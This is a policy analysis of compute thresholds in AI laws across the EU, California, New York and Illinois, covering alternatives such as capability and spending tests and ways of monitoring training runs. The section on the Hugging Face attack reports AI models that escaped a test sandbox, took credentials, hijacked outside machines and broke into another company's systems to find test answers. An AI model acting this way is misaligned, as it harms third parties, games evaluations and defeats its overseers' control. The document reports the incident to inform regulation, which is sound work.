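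A company that modifies a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of that compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that adapts the model with 10^24 FLOP is far below that limit. But developers often keep their compute figures secret. If the modifier cannot be expected to know or estimate the original compute, the guidelines use the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, a modifier who knows the original figure can use four times as much compute before becoming a provider as one who doesn't.

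artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains what follows. A company that has modified an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. As Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the guidelines, any further training by that developer belongs to the life of the same model, so it cannot start again from zero with each update.

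SB 53 has no equivalent rule, and it is not entirely clear whether the law covers a company that modifies someone else's model. A frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, a company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adapts it with 10^24 is not a frontier developer, because it used only the 10^24 itself. However, the law counts the original training run together with later modifications of "a preceding foundation model", so someone could argue that the company's total includes the original run.

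Under SB 1047, the earlier California bill, fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

### Why laws also test revenue or spending

A compute threshold already spares most small companies, because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that, at a low rental price for chips, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. But the amount of computation a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years. At that pace, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $35 million by the end of 2026, and a fixed threshold would cover smaller and smaller companies.

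SB 53 therefore applies its heavier duties only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The revenue of affiliated companies counts too, so a rich company cannot avoid the duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that the figure was $100 million until legislators raised it to meet opponents' concerns. In the same round of changes, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

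Revenue is an odd measure for this purpose. High revenue shows that a company can afford to comply, but a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could afford it too, and could train an equally powerful model. SB 53 would give that start-up only the lighter duties, while a test based on spending would cover it. SB 1047 had such a test, covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and AB 1 would introduce another. The EU uses compute alone, so a company with ten employees that crosses 10^25 FLOP gets the same classification as Google.

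### What crossing the threshold requires

President Biden's 2023 executive order required a company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model to tell the government about it, describe how it protected the weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The company did not need permission. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so many more groups can build them, and there is little evidence that scaling laws hold for them. By July 2024, one biological model's estimated training compute exceeded the lower threshold.

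The order also required reports from anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

The table shows what the laws now on the books require above their thresholds. "Large" means a developer above the revenue test.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
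| Notice | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will | None about a run | Large developers register | Developers register |
| Safety plan | Provider must assess and reduce systemic risks | Large developers publish a framework and follow it | Large developers publish a framework | Large developers publish a framework and follow it |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
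| Independent audit | None; provider evaluates the model | None | None | Yearly for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

**European Union.** The AI Act sets two levels of duties. The first applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, who must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under the Commission's guidelines, training compute above 10^23 FLOP indicates that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The draft guidelines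 had set the figure at 10^22, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that the higher figure covers fewer models. It also stresses that the figure is only an indicator. A model above it that just transcribes speech or sharpens images is not general-purpose, while a versatile model below it may be.

Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Heim and Koessler worried that a compute filter cannot justify a duty to reduce risks. They suggested that the codes of practice, which spell out the Act's duties, should vary the safeguards according to evaluation results. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines on who is covered are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but that the Commission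 will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

**California's SB 1047**, a 2024 bill, would have required much more of developers than any American law in the table. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the means to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required a yearly independent audit from 2026, according to the California Legislature's summary.

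Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and much of his veto message was about the threshold. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that they applied strict standards even to the basic functions of a large system. Heim and Koessler concede the first point, and say that other laws should deal with dangerous models that the threshold misses. The second objection is stronger against SB 1047 than it would be against a reporting rule, because the bill required demanding safeguards based directly on a model's size and cost. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 but much lighter duties.

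California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a model, covering such things as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities.

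A large developer must also publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them and how it secures its weights. The law does not specify which commitments the framework must contain, but once a company has published one, breaking it is a violation. The release report must also summarise the company's risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. The clause on civil penalties applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to publish its report breaks the law but does not face the $1 million penalty.

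The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for large frontier developers under its RAISE Act. From January 2027, these developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the New York and Illinois laws both bar private lawsuits, while California lets safety staff sue over retaliation.

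**Illinois's SB 315.** Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and predicts that they will work as a national standard, since developers will not build separate models for separate states. Unlike the other two laws, Illinois's requires an audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says this requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework and may have no financial interest in the company. The company publishes a summary and a redacted report. The audit can show that a company broke its own commitments, but a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

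Illinois will also accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, defends the approach of all three states, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules and that mandatory transparency is therefore the right place to start.

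### One model under every rule

Suppose a general-purpose model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP in total to train, slightly more than the largest Llama 3.1 model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computation would cost about $28 million. In the first case, the developer is a small company that has $50 million in revenue, spends $60 million a year on research and development, and offers the model in Europe and the United States.

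The 2023 order would not have required the company to report the model, because its 4 × 10^25 operations are 40 percent of the order's threshold. The company would have had to report it if it had been trained mainly on biological sequences, since it would then have used 400 times the lower threshold for such models. SB 1047 would not have covered the model either, unless the same amount of compute had gone into fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The fine-tuning would then have met the bill's compute and $10 million cost thresholds, and the small company would have had the full set of duties. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require nothing of the company.

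The model's training compute is four times the EU threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure its systems. The company can argue that the model is an exception, but it needs evidence about the model itself, and being small is not a legal ground for an exception.

Now suppose the developer has $20 billion in revenue, spends several billion dollars a year on research and development, and has already trained another model above 10^26. In the EU, it has the same duties for the new model as the small company. Under the 2023 order, it would still not have had to report the model, but it would have had to report any cluster of 100,000 H100 chips it used for the run. On such a cluster, the run would take about 12 days at 40 percent utilisation.

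The company's other model makes it a large frontier developer in the three states, so it must have a safety framework. But in California the framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the new model is not one. The company can release it there without a transparency report, even if tests show it is more capable than the bigger model. If the company used another 7 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the state laws would apply to the new model. The small company would also become a frontier developer at that point, but in California it would have only the lighter duties.

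### California's proposed AB 1

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to strengthen SB 53. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) gives as the reason that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold for a report. Her main example is an attack by AI agents from OpenAI on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under SB 53, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and an AI system that breaks into another company's computers may well cause neither.

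AB 1 would widen the definition to include such cases and shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. The state would assign large developers embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access to systems and staff as an employee. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that these could suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 53 gives no official that power.

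The bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the same as the EU's, according to *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026). A "large" developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so a well-funded start-up without revenue would no longer avoid the heavier duties. The 4 × 10^25 FLOP model would make both companies in the example frontier developers, and the one with $20 billion in revenue would have to admit evaluators.

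Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, expecting its authors to fix some technical problems. He anticipates the objection that rules for frontier developers protect them from competition, and replies that the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. On the same day, another legislator introduced SB 27. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to slow AI development by the developers that spend the most.

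Congress could still override state laws on the development of AI models. Newsweek describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would do so for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it when AB 1 appeared.

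## Do compute thresholds catch the right systems?

By December 2026, some critics considered compute thresholds too high and others considered them too low. Anthropic thought a threshold of 10^26 FLOP left out some of the most capable models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, thought 10^25 would cover companies nowhere near the frontier. Both could be right, because the same threshold can exclude a dangerous model and include a harmless one. Outsiders have trouble settling the argument because most developers keep their training compute secret.

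### The Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety of its scaling, disclosed on X that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Some took much less. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he also argued that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. He added that as AI does more of the research on algorithms, models could improve faster even if training runs hardly grow.

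The post does not name the models or give figures for them. It covers only released models, and "most" allows for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, cites a follow-up in which McCandlish confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from public clues, replied in the thread that the wording is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models using more than 10^26. He had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 for the initial training of the Opus 4 models, a smaller line, and now considered a figure about four times lower. If a careful outsider can be wrong by that much, a regulator can't rely on outside estimates to decide who is above a threshold.

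Nesov also pointed out that nobody knows what kind of operation the figure counts. Chips can train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and 8-bit arithmetic usually runs about twice as fast, so a month on the same cluster can produce two quite different totals. The laws count operations regardless of the number of bits.

Looking efficient benefits Anthropic, but the disclosure also strengthens the case for regulating more of its models. The company called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, although it cannot see their figures. He also wants rules to take account of what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

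The models trained with less than 10^26 operations needed no transparency report under SB 53. A hardware shortage probably doesn't explain their size, since the largest clusters of 2026 could have trained much bigger models.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's review

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the main example of an incident that SB 53 failed to cover. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two advanced models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected their isolated test environment to the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, so they obtained credentials, took over outside computers and broke into parts of the company's production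 systems.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on 10^26 FLOP. The other explanation is the law's definition of an incident, which counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. AB 1 would widen that definition. A lower compute threshold would have made no difference if OpenAI's models were already above 10^26 FLOP, and if they were below it, the state would have needed to change both the threshold and the definition to get a report.

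Governor Newsom published a review of California's AI safety laws on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of training and use, and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

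These headline recommendations concern what developers must do and what the state may stop, not how large a model must be for the rules to apply. But one of them, that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, would make the exact compute threshold matter less for the most basic duties. California would still need a way to choose which companies get outside testing throughout training, since it could hardly send testers to all of them.

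According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 implements the review's recommendations and in places goes further. Besides lowering the compute threshold, it would count a risk as catastrophic at one death or serious injury instead of 50, according to a CalMatters article reprinted in Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now agrees that the law should cover more companies.

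### How a smaller run can produce a frontier model

In 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that legislators were relying too much on compute. Hooker wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better data, training after pretraining and more computation during use can all improve a model. One of Hooker's examples is Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model that outperforms BLOOM, a 2022 model with about 22 times as many parameters.

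Comparing models by parameter count exaggerates Hooker's point, because developers now train small models on far more text. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, was trained on about 366 billion tokens, which took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much. Hooker's conclusion doesn't depend on this comparison, but the comparison shows why laws use training compute rather than parameter count.

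**Algorithmic efficiency** is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If better methods halve the compute needed for a certain capability every h months, then after t months a model that once took 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 × 2^(−t/h) FLOP

This falls to 10^25 when 2^(t/h) = 10, so t = h × log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 × h. A tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings. The result depends heavily on the halving time:

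| Halving time | Basis | Time for a 10^26 capability to reach 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 months | Older estimate used by the Reason Foundation | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | Slow end of a 2024 estimate for language models | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | Central value of the same estimate | 2.2 years |
| 7.6 months | A threefold gain every year | 2.1 years |
| 5 months | Fast end of the 2024 estimate | 1.4 years |

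The 16-month figure comes from Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which supports SB 53 but warns that a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models while still covering inefficient old ones. The 2024 estimate is from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed how well more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The threefold gain is Nesov's guess, inferred from a few models, about new pretraining methods that became available in 2026, and such a gain may not recur every year. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would need only 10^25 by about 2031.

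These rates may not apply to everyone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) separately tested many of the past decade's improvements and found that most helped little at small scale. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and this gain grows with compute. They concluded that small models had improved much more slowly than people assumed. This should somewhat reassure regulators, because a company with a small cluster may be unable to reproduce what Anthropic does with a large one.

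**Distillation** means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The student learns from worked solutions instead of discovering them, so it needs much less computation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, which DeepSeek had made mostly with its larger model, R1. The student solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning, instead of distillation, solved 47 percent.

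If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

This is less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Alibaba had pretrained the student on about 18 trillion tokens, which adds roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the finished model was still well below 10^25. The teacher, R1, was probably below it too. It uses 37 billion parameters per token, and its pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 therefore probably fell outside the EU's presumption of systemic risk, although DeepSeek reported that it was about as good at reasoning as OpenAI's best public model at the start of 2025.

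Distillation also affects how to read McCandlish's figures. Nesov suspects that Anthropic may have made one of its Opus models partly by distilling Mythos. If so, the small run depended on a large one, and a referee who supervised the large run would already have seen the source of the capability. That supervision would not help if the larger model belonged to another company or country.

Reinforcement learning has changed what developers get for their compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that developers have made little progress in scaling up pretraining since GPT-4. OpenAI increased pretraining compute by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then retired the model. Developers have since trained existing models with much more reinforcement learning, which has greatly improved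 their mathematics and software engineering. A model in pretraining gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether its final answer was right, so it learns far less from each operation.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, with the change starting around April 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove the cause, but it suggests that the older relationship between pretraining and capability is no longer enough to predict what a model can do.

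The EU and California rules count compute used for reinforcement learning, so moving compute there doesn't take a developer out of their scope. McCandlish's figures also include this compute, so the shift can't explain why they are low.

The thresholds ignore **inference compute**, the computation used to run a model after training. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so working on a problem for 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, and 100,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^16. The longer attempt may succeed where the shorter one failed, but the model's training compute is the same.

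In December 2024 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a test of abstract reasoning, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent at one setting and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much compute. The extra 12 points were very expensive, which limits how many people could use a model this way. But a government or a criminal group might pay for it on one important task. Ord made this point more generally in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), and Caputo wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that laws in several countries rested on the assumption that better models would come from larger pretraining runs.

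Simply adding inference to the count would not work. A developer can estimate its training compute before a run, but it can't know how long each customer will run the model on a task, or how many copies they will run at once. A popular, harmless chatbot could also use more operations than a dangerous model with few users.

### Would 10^25 burden small companies?

Sacks began campaigning against the lower threshold in October 2026, when a draft federal bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller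 rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The same article puts leading frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

McCandlish's post four days later casts doubt on that comparison. The largest models may well be approaching 10^27 FLOP, and Nesov expects Anthropic's next one to pass it. But if most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, models close to the frontier exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, and a threshold set near the size of the largest runs would miss them.

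Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. If Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices keep falling at the same rate, 10^25 operations will cost less than $3.5 million by the end of 2026 and around $1.5 million by the end of 2028. At the 2026 price, and with experiments included in the proportions that Denain and Wu found, a developer might need $15 million to $36 million in total, which many start-ups can raise.

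Under Anthropic's proposal, a company that passed the 10^25 compute threshold would be covered only if it also had high revenue or research spending. This answers much of the objection, because a start-up that spends $36 million would not be covered.

How well the answer works depends on whether the law counts revenue or spending on frontier research. Many software companies have revenue above $500 million and do little frontier research. Under a revenue test, one of them could count as a large frontier developer after spending a few million dollars on a single model, which is close to the outcome Sacks fears. A test of research spending would exclude it. Sacks is also partly right to say "eventually", because a fixed dollar threshold, like a fixed compute threshold, covers more companies as the industry grows.

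His objection is stronger against the EU's rules, which have no company test. AB 1 falls in between, because only its heaviest duties depend on research spending.

### How many models will each threshold cover?

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025) tried to forecast this in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected how much compute the world would use for training each year up to 2028, then divided it among models of different sizes on the basis of past patterns. Their 90 percent ranges for the total number of models by the end of 2028 are:

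- Above 10^25 FLOP: 103 to 306 models
- Above 10^26 FLOP: 45 to 148 models

They also expect the number of new models to rise each year. A regulator that could study every covered model in 2025 might need several times the staff by 2028, or would have to look at each one less closely. The number of companies would grow more slowly, because a single developer can release several such models a year.

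The forecast for 10^25 looks plausible so far. Epoch AI had found just over 30 models above that level by June 2025. The total would have to double about every two years to reach 103 by the end of 2028, or about every year to reach 306. Training compute for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, so neither pace seems excessive.

The forecast for 10^26 is harder to check. Epoch AI estimates that some 2025 models, including xAI's Grok 4, exceeded 10^26, but a proper count for 2026 would need figures that developers don't publish. McCandlish's disclosure is a reason to expect a total towards the lower end of the range, because forecasters have to extrapolate from outside estimates, and those were too high for Claude. The same error matters less at the EU's threshold of 10^25. If Nesov's original estimate of 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models was four times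 too high, the true figure would be 7.5 × 10^25, still well above that threshold.

### The alternatives

Four invented developers show how the main options differ. The relative test covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which in this example is 4 × 10^26. The company test comes from California's proposed SB 27, which Lifland and colleagues describe. It covers a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model above 10^25.

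| | Leader | Efficient rival | Start-up | Distiller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model, FLOP | 4 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Yearly research spending | $10 billion | $5 billion | $40 million | $20 million |
| Dangerous in tests? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Above 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Above 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
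| Within tenfold of the largest | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 27's company test | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Capability test | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations is the simplest change. It would cover the efficient rival, and developers could still work out in advance whether the law applies to them, but it would also cover the harmless start-up. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, the change would work for perhaps two years. The price of 10^25 operations will also keep falling. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore exempts more capable models and covers poorer companies.

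Regular updates could correct for this. The yearly advice from California's Department of Technology should reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. But California must pass a new law to make each correction, so the European Commission, which can amend its own threshold, could act sooner.

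A threshold defined relative to the largest training run rises automatically as runs get larger. Kumar and Manning expect a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to capture about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a number a regulator could plan for. Hooker also prefers thresholds that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

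A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run is difficult to apply because someone has to know how large that run is. If it used 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26, but if it used 3 × 10^26, the threshold is 3 × 10^25, and many Claude models might fall between the two. Developers would have to report their figures confidentially, and a competitor's larger run could change a developer's duties. A relative rule also assumes that only models near the frontier are dangerous. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after another company has trained one with 10^28, but the rule would no longer cover new models of its size.

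Capability tests come closest to measuring what people are worried about, and they are the only option in the table that catches the distiller. But regulators can only test a model that already exists, so tests can't give them notice of a training run. Tests are also expensive, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. A model that fails at a hacking task with 1,000 tokens of thought may succeed with 100,000, so the law would have to say how much inference compute the testers should use. Regulators would also need a way to choose which of the many thousands of models to test, and compute is the obvious candidate. Heim and Koessler largely wanted governments to use compute this way.

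Pretraining loss is a possible compromise, because developers can measure it during a run. It measures how badly a model predicts text and is often reported as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better algorithms lower the loss, so a limit on loss would capture improvements that a compute threshold misses. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures over time and suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on them. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement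 learning, where developers have recently made much of their progress. Regulators would also have to measure every model on the same text, since some text is easier to predict.

The last option is to regulate companies rather than models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would select developers by a measure such as annual spending on AI research, then apply the rules to the whole business. They think much of the risk comes from what a company does across all its models, such as how it protects its weights, what it tries in experiments and how it uses AI internally. A company-wide rule would cover the experiments and unreleased models that take up most of a developer's research compute, and it would apply whether a particular model was trained with 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust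 but Verify* (2026) treats the choice of companies as one of the main decisions in carrying out SB 53. It also reports that Ball has since joined OpenAI.

Legislators have started to combine the two approaches. A Michigan bill, as Reason Foundation describes it, has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several signs of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million of yearly spending on AI research, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training above 10^26 operations, a figure that a commission could adjust. The company would also have to develop or control systems that meet a separate capability requirement.

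Spending is also an imperfect measure. An auditor can check a company's accounts but must decide how much of a general software or chip budget counts as frontier research, and the company could try to label its spending differently or move it to a partner. A rule based on company spending also doesn't identify which of the developer's models a regulator should examine first, so SB 27 and AB 1 keep a compute threshold as well.

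The distiller with a $20 million budget escapes all of these spending tests. In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that future models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk", but it left them for a later law.

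## How could an outsider monitor a large training run?

A compute threshold or a spending test works only if someone can find out what a company has trained, and at present usually only the company can. An outsider can look for evidence in data centers and their electricity supply, the chips, the cloud companies that rent out chips, and the records of the run. Evidence about data centers is the easiest to get, but it shows only what a company could be doing. The records show what the company did, but an outsider needs its cooperation or a legal power to see them, and must then verify them.

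### Buildings and electricity

Outsiders such as Epoch AI can already estimate a large site's power from permits and satellite images, usually to within a factor of 1.4. A government could do better because it can demand the owner's power contracts and meter readings, which show how much electricity the site actually uses.

Analysts can estimate a data centre's computing speed from its power capacity. Epoch AI used OpenAI's disclosed capacity of 1.9 gigawatts to estimate that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly one for every 1,100 watts. At this ratio, a 100-megawatt site would have about 90,000 H100-equivalents and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 32 days at 40 percent utilisation. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the run could take from 23 to 45 days.

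An outside observer can say with some confidence whether a site is big enough for a given training run. But the chips there could be used to answer users' questions instead, or the owner may have rented them to someone else. Even Epoch AI, which has studied the matter closely, says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that it has no great estimate for each of the five developers with the most compute, though it is more confident about their combined share.

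### Tracking the chips

Chip sales give a second estimate of who has how much compute. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold from company earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage, then divides those chips among the known buyers. It warns that this is no substitute for analysts' proprietary research. A regulator with access to the manufacturers' order books would not need to estimate sales, but it would still lose track of chips that the first buyer resold.

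*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory that lists the owner of every advanced AI chip, so that monitors could keep track of chips that are resold. Monitors would first count chips at the factories that make them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or smaller. Monitors would then follow the chips through cutting and packaging to the final owner, and whoever last held a missing batch would have to account for it. Owners would report resales and damaged chips, and inspectors would check a random sample.

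An international consortium would have to run the directory, since no single country contains the whole supply chain. The directory would also start out incomplete, because companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023 and governments may be unable to find them all.

American legislators have been working on a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The department could choose among several kinds, including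 periodic audits at the buyer's site and signal-based checks of the chip's location.

Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method can therefore show that a chip is still in roughly the right region, but not which building it is in.

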